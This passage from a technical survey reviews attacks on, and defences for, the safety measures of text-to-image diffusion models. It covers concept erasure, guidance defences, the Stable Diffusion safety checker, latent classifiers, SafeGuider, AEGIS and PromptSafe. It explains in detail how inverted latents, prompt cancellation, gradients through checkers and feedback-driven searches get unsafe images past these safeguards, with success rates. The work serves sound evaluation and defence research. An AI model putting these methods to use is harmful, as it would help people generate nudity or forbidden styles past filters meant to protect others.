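Two other editing methods, ESD and UCE, suppressed concepts more strongly, but the attacks still made those concepts appear several times more often, in some cases raising the rate from zero. ESD and UCE also did more damage to other concepts. After ESD erased the Star Wars robot R2-D2, the model often failed to draw C-3PO.

A CLIP score can rise because of stripes or a similar texture, so it is weaker evidence than a person's judgement. In the zebra test, the highest-scoring images from the subtraction attack did show zebras.

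### Who can combine prompts

These attacks need a sampler that accepts several weighted prompts, but they don't need gradients or access to the model's weights. Kim and Qi group them with attacks that need access to the model's latents, but the formula requires control of only the prompts and their weights. Petsiuk and Saenko report that some commercial services have offered that control. A service that accepts only one prompt per image blocks these attacks.

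Petsiuk and Saenko did not test SLD because they thought anyone who can combine prompts could trivially disable or cancel it. For an ordinary negative prompt, n, the algebra supports them. The formula for a negative prompt can be rearranged as

ε(zₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅)] − (w − 1) · [ε(zₜ, n) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

An attacker who adds n as an extra prompt with weight w − 1 cancels the last term exactly and gets the undefended image. SLD's weights vary across the latent and its momentum depends on earlier steps, so an extra prompt with a fixed weight would cancel it only approximately. These conclusions rest on the formulas, not on an experiment.

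The case against SAFREE is weaker. The attack exploits edits that affect only prompts close to the erased concept, whereas SAFREE looks for tokens related to that concept in any prompt it receives. If it cleaned each prompt separately, it might flag "zebra" in the cake prompt too. An ordinary keyword filter would also catch that prompt, since it contains the word "zebra".

### Recovering the noise behind a picture

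The second route needs no text. Some samplers are deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. Running such a sampler backwards from a finished image gives an estimate of the noise that would produce it. Researchers call this estimate an inverted latent. Image editors use this technique, known as DDIM inversion, to change part of an image while keeping the rest.

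Someone with a picture of an aeroplane can recover its starting noise and give that noise, with an empty prompt, to a model from which aeroplanes have supposedly been erased. The prompted and unprompted predictions are then identical, so classifier-free guidance has no effect. The prompt also lacks the word "airplane", so an edit that changed the model's response to that word isn't triggered.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared this route with text prompts and learned embeddings in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased each of ten everyday objects and animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. They generated 150 reference images for each class and used an object detector to check the edited models' output for the erased class. The unedited model produced the requested class 96.1 per cent of the time from ordinary prompts.

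The attacker computes the embedding or noise on the edited model in the white-box tests and on the original public model in the black-box tests. In both cases, the attacker can insert the result directly into the edited model, which a service with only a text box would not allow. The table gives the share of images that contained the erased class.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
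| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, black-box, slightly altered reference pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
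| Inverted latent, prompt naming the object, black-box | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Receler's training made it resistant to adversarial prompts and transferred embeddings, but gave it almost no protection against inverted latents. A tester who tried only prompts would have ranked it well ahead of the other two methods. In the black-box tests, naming the object made the attack less successful, probably because the name activated the edit that the empty prompt had avoided.

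The attacker did not need a public model that exactly matched the target. The rates were still between 78.1 and 90.5 per cent with noise computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an empty prompt.

### A repair that acts on the latent

Weng and colleagues also proposed IRECE, an inference-time repair that looks for the erased object in the partly denoised latent. At one step, about a fifth of the way through sampling, it uses the model's cross-attention layers to find the regions that respond most strongly to the object's name. It replaces those regions with fresh random noise, and the edited model fills them in during the remaining steps.

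This roughly halved the recovery rates with an empty prompt:

| Edited model | White-box, before | White-box, after | Black-box, before | Black-box, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |

The results varied widely by object. In the white-box tests, the share of images containing trucks fell to between 9.3 and 26.7 per cent, but cars still appeared in 62.7 to 82.0 per cent.

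IRECE is the only inference-time defence that any of the three studies tested against its attack, and Weng and colleagues tested it only on top of models with edited weights. They computed the noise without IRECE and report no attack designed to defeat it. Since IRECE checks the latent once, an attacker could look for starting noise that keeps the object's attention score below the threshold at that step. More simply, the attacker could run the generator again, because IRECE draws new noise each time and the object may survive.

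### Reconstruction or memory

An inverted latent carries a lot of information about the original picture, so an edited model might reproduce an aeroplane without retaining knowledge of what aeroplanes look like. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to show that edited models do retain this knowledge. Their white-box attack needs the edited weights and a picture of the concept.

Ordinary inversion is inexact because each step needs the model's prediction at the next, noisier latent, which has not been computed yet. It uses the prediction at the current latent instead, and the errors build up, especially with an empty prompt. TINA adjusts each new latent until it is consistent with the model's prediction at that same latent. The edited model then generates an image from the resulting noise, again without text.

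TINA recovered Van Gogh's style and pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, from models that had resisted text-based attacks. Its weakest result was 44 per cent for Van Gogh on STEREO, an editing method that also trains against adversarial inputs. When it failed, it recovered the composition but not the brushwork. Xiang and colleagues still concluded that existing methods only obscure concepts.

The same group then found a serious flaw in this evidence. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on an untrained network with random weights. TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60 per cent of cases and a celebrity's face in 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 86 per cent for ordinary inversion.

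They traced the false successes to the size of the latents. When a sampler adds noise to a picture, the sum of the latent's squared values should rise predictably towards the level of pure noise. On the random network it fell instead, so the supposed starting noise did not behave like noise. TINA+ penalises paths on which this sum drops far below the expected level, and starts the inversion from a slightly noised version of the picture. The table compares both attacks with UnlearnDiff, which optimises prompts, and Concept Inversion, which learns an embedding.

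| Concept and model | UnlearnDiff | Concept Inversion | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | 32% | 8% | 70% | 60% |
| Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 70% | 68% |
| Van Gogh, STEREO | 0% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Tench, ESD | 46% | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| Tench, STEREO | 2% | 2% | 72% | 66% |
| Van Gogh, random network | – | – | 60% | 0% |

TINA scored 44 per cent against STEREO, which was lower than its score on a random network containing no information about Van Gogh, so that result is not evidence that the edited model retained his style. The TINA+ results are much better evidence, because the attack failed on the random network and still worked on the edited ones. A stricter control would be a network trained normally on pictures that include no Van Gogh, since a good general image model may be able to reconstruct a style that was absent from its training data.

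The finding also weakens the evidence from the most striking figures in *M-ErasureBench*, which came from ordinary inversion with an empty prompt. Rates above 90 per cent show that the erased object can reappear, but some of them may reflect information in the noise instead of information the model retained.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) warns that a high attack success rate can come from fooling the detector, so it also requires the output to match the target prompt. That check would probably not have exposed TINA's false successes, because the random network's images closely resembled the target pictures.

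A different experiment better supports the claim that edited models retain erased concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) had the original model perform the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and an edited model perform the rest. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 62.1 per cent of images completed by UCE, 21.2 per cent of those completed by STEREO, and 3.2 per cent of those completed by a model trained directly to make the concept less likely. The unfinished images came from the same original model each time, so the differences must come from the models that finished them. The model with the lowest rate was also worse than UCE at generating unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2 per cent of its images, compared with 75.0 per cent for UCE.

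### Chosen noise against an inference-time defence

Lu and colleagues distinguish models that have lost a concept from models that only avoid generating it. A generator protected only by SLD or SAFREE always retains the concept, so its protection depends on whether the defence reacts when the style comes from the starting noise. None of these studies tested whether it does.

The formulas suggest that the answer differs between defences. SAFREE has almost nothing to clean in an empty prompt, so it should offer little protection. SLD, by contrast, computes its safety prediction from the current latent at every step. With an empty prompt, its formula becomes

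ε(zₜ, ∅) − w · γₜ

The safety term γₜ can still push the image away from the forbidden concept, and a negative prompt also keeps working. Noise recovered without the defence might therefore fail, and an attacker would have to include the safety term in the inversion, as Pham and colleagues did when they learned embeddings against SLD. A white-box tester could try this on any open model.

Few outsiders could use recovered noise against a hosted service, because the operator normally draws the starting noise, and a user who can pick a seed still can't supply a latent. Services that edit uploaded pictures are a partial exception, since they may invert the picture and give the user indirect control of the noise. The user must already have a picture of the concept, but that is a minor obstacle for someone who wants more paintings in a style they can photograph. Despite the limits on access, Kim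 and Qi consider attacks that use latents essential for stress-testing.

Image-to-video generators accept a picture as an ordinary input, so a defence that checks only the prompt would miss a style supplied that way. None of the three studies tested video. Defences that work on the latent, such as IRECE or the latent optimisation in *EGLOCE* (2026), at least have access to information that the prompt lacks. Petsiuk and Saenko recommend that high-risk systems also check images after generation.

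## Classifiers that check finished images and unfinished latents

A classifier that checks the finished image can catch attacks that SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) may miss, such as those that use learned embeddings or recovered noise. But an attacker can search for images that the classifier mislabels. Some newer classifiers check the partly denoised latent instead, so they can stop or redirect the sampler before the image is finished. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated classifiers that check finished images, but the newer ones have been tested mostly on fixed prompts.

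### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's image encoder to turn each finished image into a vector, v. It then compares v with 17 fixed vectors, each of which represents an unwanted concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way:

cos(v, Cᵢ) = (v · Cᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖Cᵢ‖)

Here Cᵢ is the vector for concept i, and tᵢ is that concept's threshold. The checker blocks the image if cos(v, Cᵢ) exceeds tᵢ for any concept. The concept vectors come from short pieces of text. They can be compared with image vectors because CLIP was trained to place pictures close to their captions, so the vector for "zebra" lies near the vectors for pictures of zebras. Three additional "special care" vectors represent depictions of children, and the checker lowers the thresholds when an image comes close to one of them.

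The developers published the code, the vectors and the thresholds, but not the words the vectors encode. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the words with a dictionary attack. They ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP's text encoder and looked for matching vectors. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two.

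All 17 forbidden concepts concerned sexual content, so the checker let through the violent and gory pictures that Rando and colleagues tried. It also blocked some harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate one politician jumping into a swimming pool, but none when the prompt named a different politician or just "a man". CLIP happened to place pictures of the first politician close to one of the forbidden concepts.

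The checker has another weakness because CLIP produces a single vector for the whole picture. Anything else in the scene pulls that vector away from the forbidden concept, an effect that Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution. As an invented example, suppose a checker blocks pictures whose similarity to the concept "zebra" is above 0.5, and the zebra and its surroundings contribute to the vector at right angles to each other. If they contribute equally, the similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the checker blocks the picture. If the surroundings contribute three times as much as the zebra, the similarity falls to 1/√10, or 0.32, and the picture passes even though the zebra is clearly visible. In the study, one diluted prompt got past the real checker about half the time. Rando and colleagues suggest dividing each image into parts and checking them separately.

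The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users from reading explicit terms. Rando and colleagues thought hiding them did more harm than good, because people building applications on the model could not tell that the checker ignored violence.

### Putting the checker in the attacker's objective

Attackers can also use a public checker to calculate how to evade it. The image encoder is a neural network and cosine similarity is a smooth function, so an attacker can compute how each pixel affects each similarity score. They can then carry that gradient back through the decoder and the sampler to any input they control. The attacker can use the similarity scores for this, rather than the final decision to block or pass, which has no useful gradient.

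The attacker's objective then rewards outputs that resemble the picture the attacker wants and penalises similarity to the forbidden vectors. Some pictures can satisfy both aims because the checker only approximates the concept. Hiding the words behind the vectors doesn't prevent this attack, since it requires only the vectors.

Four attacks use this idea, and they differ in the inputs they change. MMA-Diffusion (2024) tunes a string of prompt tokens until the text encoder treats it like the unwanted concept, and alters the input picture so that the output passes the checker. Reusing only its prompts as a static attack set, as one group did for a video defence, leaves out the part that deals with the checker.

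*AdvI2I* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacks image-editing models, which take a photograph and a written instruction. It changes only the photograph and leaves the instruction harmless. The attack trains a network that can alter new photographs without a separate search for each one. The first version ignores the checker, while the second, AdvI2I-Adaptive, adds the checker's similarity scores to the objective. Zeng and colleagues also rebuilt MMA-Diffusion for the same task.

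The table gives the attack success rate for nudity, which is the share of 200 test cases where a separate detector found nudity in the edited picture. When the checker was on, an attack counted as a success only if the picture also passed the checker.

| Attack | InstructPix2Pix, no checker | InstructPix2Pix, checker on | Stable Diffusion Inpainting, no checker | Stable Diffusion Inpainting, checker on |
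|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 68.5% | 64.5% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| AdvI2I | 81.5% | 18.0% | 82.5% | 10.5% |
| AdvI2I-Adaptive | 78.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

The checker looked like the best defence in the study against the first version of AdvI2I. The adaptive version removed most of that protection, and its success rate without a checker was only about four percentage points lower than the first version's. The checker also barely reduced the success rate of the adapted MMA-Diffusion, as expected for an attack designed to pass it, but these figures do not measure the original MMA-Diffusion.

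The results for violence are harder to explain. On InstructPix2Pix, the checker cut AdvI2I's success rate from 80.0 to 32.5 per cent, even though Rando and colleagues had found that none of the checker's concepts concerned violence. Most of the test photographs showed human bodies, so the images may have matched the checker's vectors for sexual content. The adaptive version of AdvI2I succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases.

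Zeng and colleagues allowed fairly large changes to the photographs. Their main figures match those they report for a limit of 64/255 per colour value, eight times the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests of diffusion purification. At a limit of 32/255, the adaptive attack still succeeded in 61.0 per cent of cases with the checker on.

In the same experiments, guidance defences did little when the concept came from the image. On InstructPix2Pix, SLD reduced AdvI2I's success rate for nudity only from 81.5 to 78.0 per cent, and a negative prompt reduced it to 79.5 per cent. SLD's formula responds to the current latent as well as the prompt, so it could have done better. Zeng and colleagues had adjusted its settings because even the Medium strength spoiled ordinary edits, and this adjustment may have weakened it. They also tried adding random noise to the uploaded photograph, as DiffPure does, but without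 the denoising. This lowered the rate to 64.5 per cent, but the adaptive version of the attack, which had trained with such noise, reached 73.0 per cent.

In *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) also alter only the input picture, and they credit MMA-Diffusion with the idea of adding the checker to the objective. Their penalty includes the published thresholds, so it drops to zero once a picture is safely below them. Their success rates for inpainting count pictures that a checker flags, so the rates measure how often the attack produces the concept, but not how often it evades the checker.

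Pan, Liew and colleagues (*AdjointDPM*, 2023) developed a general way to compute gradients through the sampler and used it to audit the Stable Diffusion checker. They took a prompt and starting noise that produced a blocked picture, then changed only the noise, searching for similar noise that would produce a similar picture the checker would pass. Their objective used the forbidden embeddings from Rando and colleagues' study. They found examples that worked but give no success rate for Stable Diffusion.

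Pan and colleagues' figure of 51.2 per cent comes from a different test. A smaller diffusion model generated 830 pictures from ten classes, and the attack changed the noise to make an ordinary image classifier mislabel them. Any wrong label counted, which made the task easier than getting a picture past a safety checker while keeping the unwanted concept in it. But a better optimiser might have succeeded more often. They used the adjoint method, which had produced weak attacks on DiffPure, although they reformulated the equations to reduce numerical error.

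As with recovered noise, few outsiders could use this method against a hosted service. It is still a useful test because the prompt stays the same, so any success must come from the checker's mistakes.

### Evading an unknown checker

An operator could keep the checker private, which would stop an attacker from differentiating through it. In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection this gives. Their attacker is an ordinary user of a generator that accepts a picture along with the prompt. The attacker can make a barely visible change to the picture, but does not know the generator's internals or the checker's design, concepts or thresholds. The attacker does have a public encoder similar to the generator's and a rough idea of what safety checkers usually block.

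The attacker also learns whether the checker accepted or rejected each result, so even refusals provide information, as with RPG-RT. The main test allows up to 20 attempts. The attacker tries to produce a particular picture, specified by either a written description or a reference image.

Shi and colleagues tested three checkers separately: Stable Diffusion's own, a vision transformer (ViT) trained to label whole images as safe or unsafe, and NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. They counted an attack as successful if the result passed the checker and its CLIP similarity to the target was above a set threshold. The table gives the share of targets for which the attack succeeded.

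| Generator and type of target | Stable Diffusion's checker | ViT classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, written | 84.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| SDXL, written | 96.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2, written | 51.0% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, picture | 79.5% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| SDXL, picture | 98.0% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2, picture | 64.0% | 81.5% | 82.0% |

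Successful attacks needed between one and about nine attempts on average. An older attack, SneakyPrompt, needed 36 to 40 for written targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

No separate judge confirmed that the pictures counted as successes were unsafe. A picture can resemble its target in composition and subject but leave out the forbidden part, in which case the checker is right to pass it. The high success rates may therefore overstate how often the checkers failed. Pictures that get past a checker often miss the target. On Kandinsky, every attack got past the checkers, but only 51 to 64 per cent of attacks with written targets counted as successes.

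Attacks succeeded much more often with feedback. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with written targets, 39 to 63 per cent of attacks got past the checkers without feedback, and 90 to 100 per cent did when the attacker could refine the picture over several attempts. With picture targets, the rates were 0.5 to 7.5 per cent without feedback and 18.5 to 80 per cent with it. Keeping the checker private therefore gives real protection against picture targets if the operator also limits attempts. But a service that allows 20 requests and blacks out rejected images provides all the feedback this attack needs.

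Shi and colleagues show that the altered pictures also worked as input to an image-to-video generator, but they give only an example and no success rate.

### Stopping generation early

A check on the finished image runs only after the generator has finished. A video clip takes far more computation than an image, so recognising an unsafe request after a few steps would save a lot of time and money. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CSTI, a detector that does this after 15 of 50 denoising steps.

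CSTI uses the two predictions that classifier-free guidance already requires. At steps 5, 10 and 15, it takes the hidden states from one layer of the denoiser, once with the prompt and once without, and subtracts them:

Dₜ = Hₜ(c) − Hₜ(∅)

This is similar to the bracket in the guidance formula, but it compares values inside the network instead of its final predictions. The layer has many channels, each tracking a feature across the image. For each channel, CSTI computes the mean and the root mean square of Dₜ over all positions. The root mean square measures how strongly the prompt changed the channel, regardless of direction. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score.

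Li and colleagues trained each detector on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, with no attack prompts. For deployment, they set the threshold using a separate set of 200 harmless prompts. If the detector's score exceeds this threshold, the sampler stops without decoding an image. Otherwise, it continues exactly as it would have without the detector.

CSTI was tested on five generators with eight sets of prompts for nudity and violence, including P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. For a fair comparison with other detectors, every threshold was set so that 5 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts caused a false alarm. CSTI detected between 92.4 and 95.8 per cent of the unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. Wukong, which reads early features of the denoiser through a small additional decoder, detected between 76.2 and 86.9 per cent. CSTI's lowest detection rate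 on the MMA-Diffusion prompts was 78.35 per cent, on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stopping early saved 61 to 72 per cent of the generation time.

False alarms can rise when harmless prompts resemble forbidden ones. After training on 200 similar examples, CSTI wrongly stopped 5.27 per cent of a collection of such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Subtracting these detection rates from 100 does not give an attack success rate, because detecting an unsafe prompt counts in CSTI's favour even if the generator would have failed to produce the unsafe image. More importantly, all the prompts came from fixed collections. Leaving attack prompts out of the training data made the test fairer, because the detector could not memorise them, but no attacker in the study knew anything about CSTI. Li and colleagues tested Wukong on the same prompts, so the comparison does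 not show how either detector would perform against an attack designed for it.

A white-box attack on CSTI would be fairly easy to build because the risk score is differentiable. A tester could add it to the objective of a prompt or embedding search, just as AdvI2I-Adaptive added the similarity scores. The gradient would have to pass through only the first 15 steps, so it would take less computation than the gradient for a check on the finished image. An attacker who can only type prompts would have less control over the hidden states and might still fail, but nobody can tell from the existing tests.

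If an attacker supplies recovered noise with an empty prompt, Dₜ in the formula is zero at every step, so CSTI would give every image made this way the same score, whatever it showed. An operator could reject empty prompts, but a very vague prompt might also give CSTI little signal.

CSTI makes only one decision, so it might miss content that appears later. An object would usually have to appear before step 15. An artistic style depends more on texture and brushwork, so it would be a good test of whether content can appear after this check.

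### Steering with a predicted picture

Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), the method in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also uses a classifier during sampling, but to change the picture instead of stopping it. Most image classifiers cannot read a noisy latent. STG therefore uses the denoiser's current noise prediction to estimate what the finished latent will be:

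ẑ₀ = [zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε(zₜ, c)] / √αₜ

Here αₜ plays the same role as in DiffPure's noising formula, so the equation subtracts all the predicted noise in one go. STG decodes the estimate into a rough picture and gives it a safety score, g. It then adjusts the text embedding, c, in the direction that raises the score:

c ← c + ρ · ∇g

The gradient ∇g shows how a small change to each number in the embedding would affect the score, and ρ sets the size of the adjustment. STG adjusts the embedding only during the middle steps, and only when the predicted picture looks unsafe enough to pass a threshold.

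The choice of g determines what STG removes. For nudity, it uses NudeNet's confidence scores. For an artist's style, it uses CLIP to compare the picture's match to the word "art" with its match to the artist's name. When STG suppressed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o picked him from five artists for 30 per cent of the pictures, compared with 100 per cent without a defence, 60 per cent with SLD and 45 per cent with SAFREE.

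On Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, STG produced safe images 79 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on its settings, while SAFREE did so 36 per cent of the time. SAFREE's unsafe rate of 64 per cent is almost exactly what Cao and colleagues measured, and far above Yoon and colleagues' figure. The paper attributes the gap between its SAFREE result and Yoon and colleagues' to different versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, and says that the official set is harder. The different versions probably also explain most of the disagreement between Yoon and colleagues and Cao and colleagues.

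STG takes more time and memory than the simpler defences. In one comparison, it raised the time to generate four images from 15.8 seconds to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds, and memory use from about 8 to 45 gigabytes. Lower-precision arithmetic halved the memory use. A video version would have to decode and score a predicted clip at each step it checked.

Most of the robustness tests reused prompts from Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt. One test was white-box and used Concept Inversion, Pham and colleagues' attack, to learn a token that produced violent images. STG outperformed the other training-free defences in this test, but it was protecting a model whose weights its developers had already edited. The paper does not specify whether the attack's objective included STG. This matters because Concept Inversion defeated negative prompts only when its objective included the defence.

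Careless test code could make STG look stronger than it is, because STG's correction is itself a gradient, like MimicDiffusion's guidance, and the threshold switches the correction on and off abruptly.

An attacker might not need to differentiate through the correction, because STG makes no correction when NudeNet classifies a picture as harmless. *Mirage* reports many attacks that got past NudeNet when it was checking finished images, and the STG paper acknowledges that attackers could target such external classifiers. The paper also used NudeNet to score most of its nudity results, so the evaluation could miss the same nudity that the correction missed. STG still outperformed the other methods when a different classifier scored the images.

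### Why two guards can fail together

If NudeNet both steers the sampler and checks the finished image, the check adds little protection against images that NudeNet cannot recognise. The value of a second safeguard depends on how often it catches what the first one misses.

Suppose one guard misses 5 per cent of unsafe pictures and another misses 10 per cent. Of 1,000 unsafe pictures, the first misses 50 and the second 100. If their errors are independent, the second guard misses 10 per cent of the first guard's 50, which leaves 5 pictures, or 0.5 per cent. But if the second guard misses all 50, then 5 per cent get through and the second guard has contributed nothing. The overlap decides the result:

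| Share of the first guard's misses that the second also misses | Unsafe pictures that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

Testing the two guards separately would give the same 5 and 10 per cent in every row, so a tester has to run both on the same pictures to find the overlap.

The difference grows when people can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is about 39 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it is above 99 per cent.

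These calculations still assume that unsafe pictures arrive at random, but an attacker chooses which pictures the guards check. A picture that gets past only one guard is useless to the attacker, so a search that uses feedback from the whole system will concentrate on pictures that get past both. Once the search finds a reliable way to make them, most of the attacker's pictures may get through, even if such pictures make up only 0.5 per cent of the original test set. Guards whose errors are independent on a test set may therefore still fail on the same pictures under attack.

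Guards that have something in common are likely to make the same errors. Two checkers built on CLIP may both miss a small object in a busy scene, and two checkers that define unsafe content as nudity will both pass gore. Guards that examine different things can also fail together. Zeng and colleagues found that a filter for unnatural text cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 100 to 6 per cent. That filter would be useless against AdvI2I, which leaves the written instruction harmless, so under that attack a system with a prompt filter and an image checker is no safer than one with the image checker alone.

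*Mirage* provides some evidence that different checkers share weaknesses. Shi and colleagues made one change to their attack, without tailoring it to any checker or using feedback. With written targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the change raised the share of attacks that got through from 43 to 63 per cent for Stable Diffusion's checker, from 20 to 40 per cent for the ViT classifier and from 14 to 39 per cent for NudeNet. With picture targets, it made almost no difference. They tested each checker alone, so their figures do not show how many pictures would have passed all three.

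## SafeGuider, AEGIS and PromptSafe, which report surviving adaptive attacks

Most of the defences described so far either failed against an attack designed for them or never faced one. SafeGuider, AEGIS and PromptSafe are image defences whose designers built such attacks. SafeGuider and AEGIS lost almost none of their effectiveness, while PromptSafe became measurably weaker but still blocked most unsafe images. Together they are the best available evidence that an inference-time defence can withstand adaptive attacks.

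### SafeGuider and the end of the prompt

CLIP's text encoder puts a marker token at the end of every prompt, and the vector for that token gathers information from all the others. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that these vectors form separate clusters for ordinary captions and for attack prompts. The clusters were furthest apart for attacks that add strings of odd symbols. Attacks that swap forbidden words for milder ones were only about half as far from the captions, so they are harder to detect.

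Qi and colleagues trained a small classifier, the recogniser, on about 16,000 end vectors. If a prompt's safety score is above 0.5, it goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, SafeGuider searches for tokens to delete until the score reaches at least 0.8, while keeping the end vector fairly similar to the original, and sends the edited prompt to the generator. A version aimed at art styles might cut "in the style of Van Gogh" from a prompt for a lighthouse, so that the generator draws an ordinary one.

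On six fixed prompt collections for sexual content, at most 5.48 per cent of the prompts got past the recogniser. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of harmless captions.

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against an adaptive attacker who has white-box access to the generator and knows exactly how SafeGuider works. They started from the P4D prompts, of which 0.46 per cent got past the recogniser and produced nudity. Adding extra end markers in various places had no effect, because SafeGuider uses only the final marker's vector.

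They then optimised the prompts, combining MMA-Diffusion's objective with a new term for evading the recogniser:

L = (1 − δ) · L_concept + δ · L_evasion

The attack tries to minimise L. L_concept falls as the prompt's encoding becomes more like that of the unwanted concept, L_evasion falls as the recogniser rates the prompt safer, and δ sets the balance between them. With δ at 0, the success rate stayed at 0.46 per cent. With δ at 1, 7.34 per cent of the prompts got past the recogniser, but only 13.33 per cent of those produced nudity, for an overall success rate of 0.98 per cent. The highest success rate was 1.84 per cent, with δ at 0.5. The percentages fit a collection of 218 prompts, which would mean that the attack at its best succeeded with four prompts, compared with one for the fixed collection.

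Qi and colleagues also replaced the end vector directly with one from a harmless prompt. This got past the recogniser, but they discount it because nobody could turn the altered embedding back into a prompt. That is fair for a service that accepts only text, but an attacker who can insert embeddings, like the one in Pham and colleagues' study, can easily get past the recogniser.

The 1.84 per cent figure also leaves out every prompt the recogniser caught. SafeGuider rewrites those prompts and generates a picture, which may still be unsafe. On the fixed P4D prompts, SafeGuider reduced the nudity NudeNet detected by 82.57 per cent, leaving about a sixth. Since almost none of these prompts got past the recogniser, most of the remaining nudity must have come from rewritten ones. The success rate against the whole system is therefore unknown, and probably well above 1.84 per cent.

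### AEGIS and the heads that carry a concept

AEGIS acts inside the denoiser. It is meant to stop visual synonyms, the paper's term for harmless descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden concept. For instance, someone who wants a Van Gogh sky might ask for thick, swirling strokes of blue and yellow without naming him. In the experiments, the generator's hidden states for such prompts at first resembled those for harmless prompts, then moved towards those for openly unsafe ones during the middle denoising steps.

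An attention layer has several heads that work separately before the layer adds up their outputs. To find the heads that carry a concept, the designers ran the generator on an anchor prompt, a plain description of the concept. They measured how closely the direction of each head's output for other prompts matched the direction of its output for the anchor. A regression that sets most of its weights to zero picked out the heads that best separated 60 visual synonyms from 60 harmless prompts. About a tenth of the heads accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the total weight.

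During generation, AEGIS changes the output of only those heads:

v′ = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

Here v is the head's output, a is its output for the anchor prompt, and â is a scaled to length 1. α is the strength of the push, and ω is a gate between 0 and 1. If the cosine similarity between v and a is zero or negative, AEGIS leaves v unchanged. For nudity, α is 6 and β is 0.01, so the gate works almost like a switch and is fully open once the similarity reaches 0.01. With these settings, if v points exactly along a, the formula turns it into −5v, which is five times as long and points the opposite way.

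With the defence, between 1 and 9 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained nudity, depending on the prompt collection, compared with 45 to 98 per cent without it. The quality of ordinary images barely changed (FID was 68.99, compared with 68.58). This matters because a defence can also reduce nudity by ruining the images. Steering randomly chosen heads, for example, cut the success rate of attacks to 1 per cent or less but raised FID to 260.

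The adaptive attack in *AEGIS* has white-box access and tries to keep the gates closed while the other nine tenths of the heads supply the concept. It optimises the vectors of a few tokens at the end of the prompt on a surrogate denoising process, using an objective with two terms. One penalises activity along the anchor directions in the steered heads, and the other keeps the altered prompt's embedding close to the original. The attack then generates images with AEGIS on.

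The attack learned to avoid the steered heads, but the embedding moved far from the original, and the success rate stayed near zero however the designers balanced the two terms. They take this as evidence that the steered heads are robust, safety-relevant parts of the generator.

A less flattering explanation is that the altered prompts may have stopped describing anything unsafe. Neither term in the attack's objective rewards producing the unsafe concept. Only closeness to the original embedding preserves the concept, and the attack lost much of that closeness.

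*AEGIS* does not report what the same prompts generate with the defence switched off. That comparison would show whether AEGIS removed the concept or the attack had changed the prompts so that they no longer produced it even without the defence.

The fixed Ring-A-Bell prompts, which were not designed against AEGIS, succeeded 9 per cent of the time for nudity. The adaptive attack did worse than these older prompts, so it was probably weak. A better objective, following Pham and colleagues, would be to find an embedding that makes the steered denoiser's prediction match the unsteered denoiser's prediction for the concept.

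### PromptSafe and its gate

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defends the generator by putting a soft prompt, a learned vector that corresponds to no word, in front of the user's prompt to keep a concept out. Concept Inversion learns the same kind of vector to bring a concept back.

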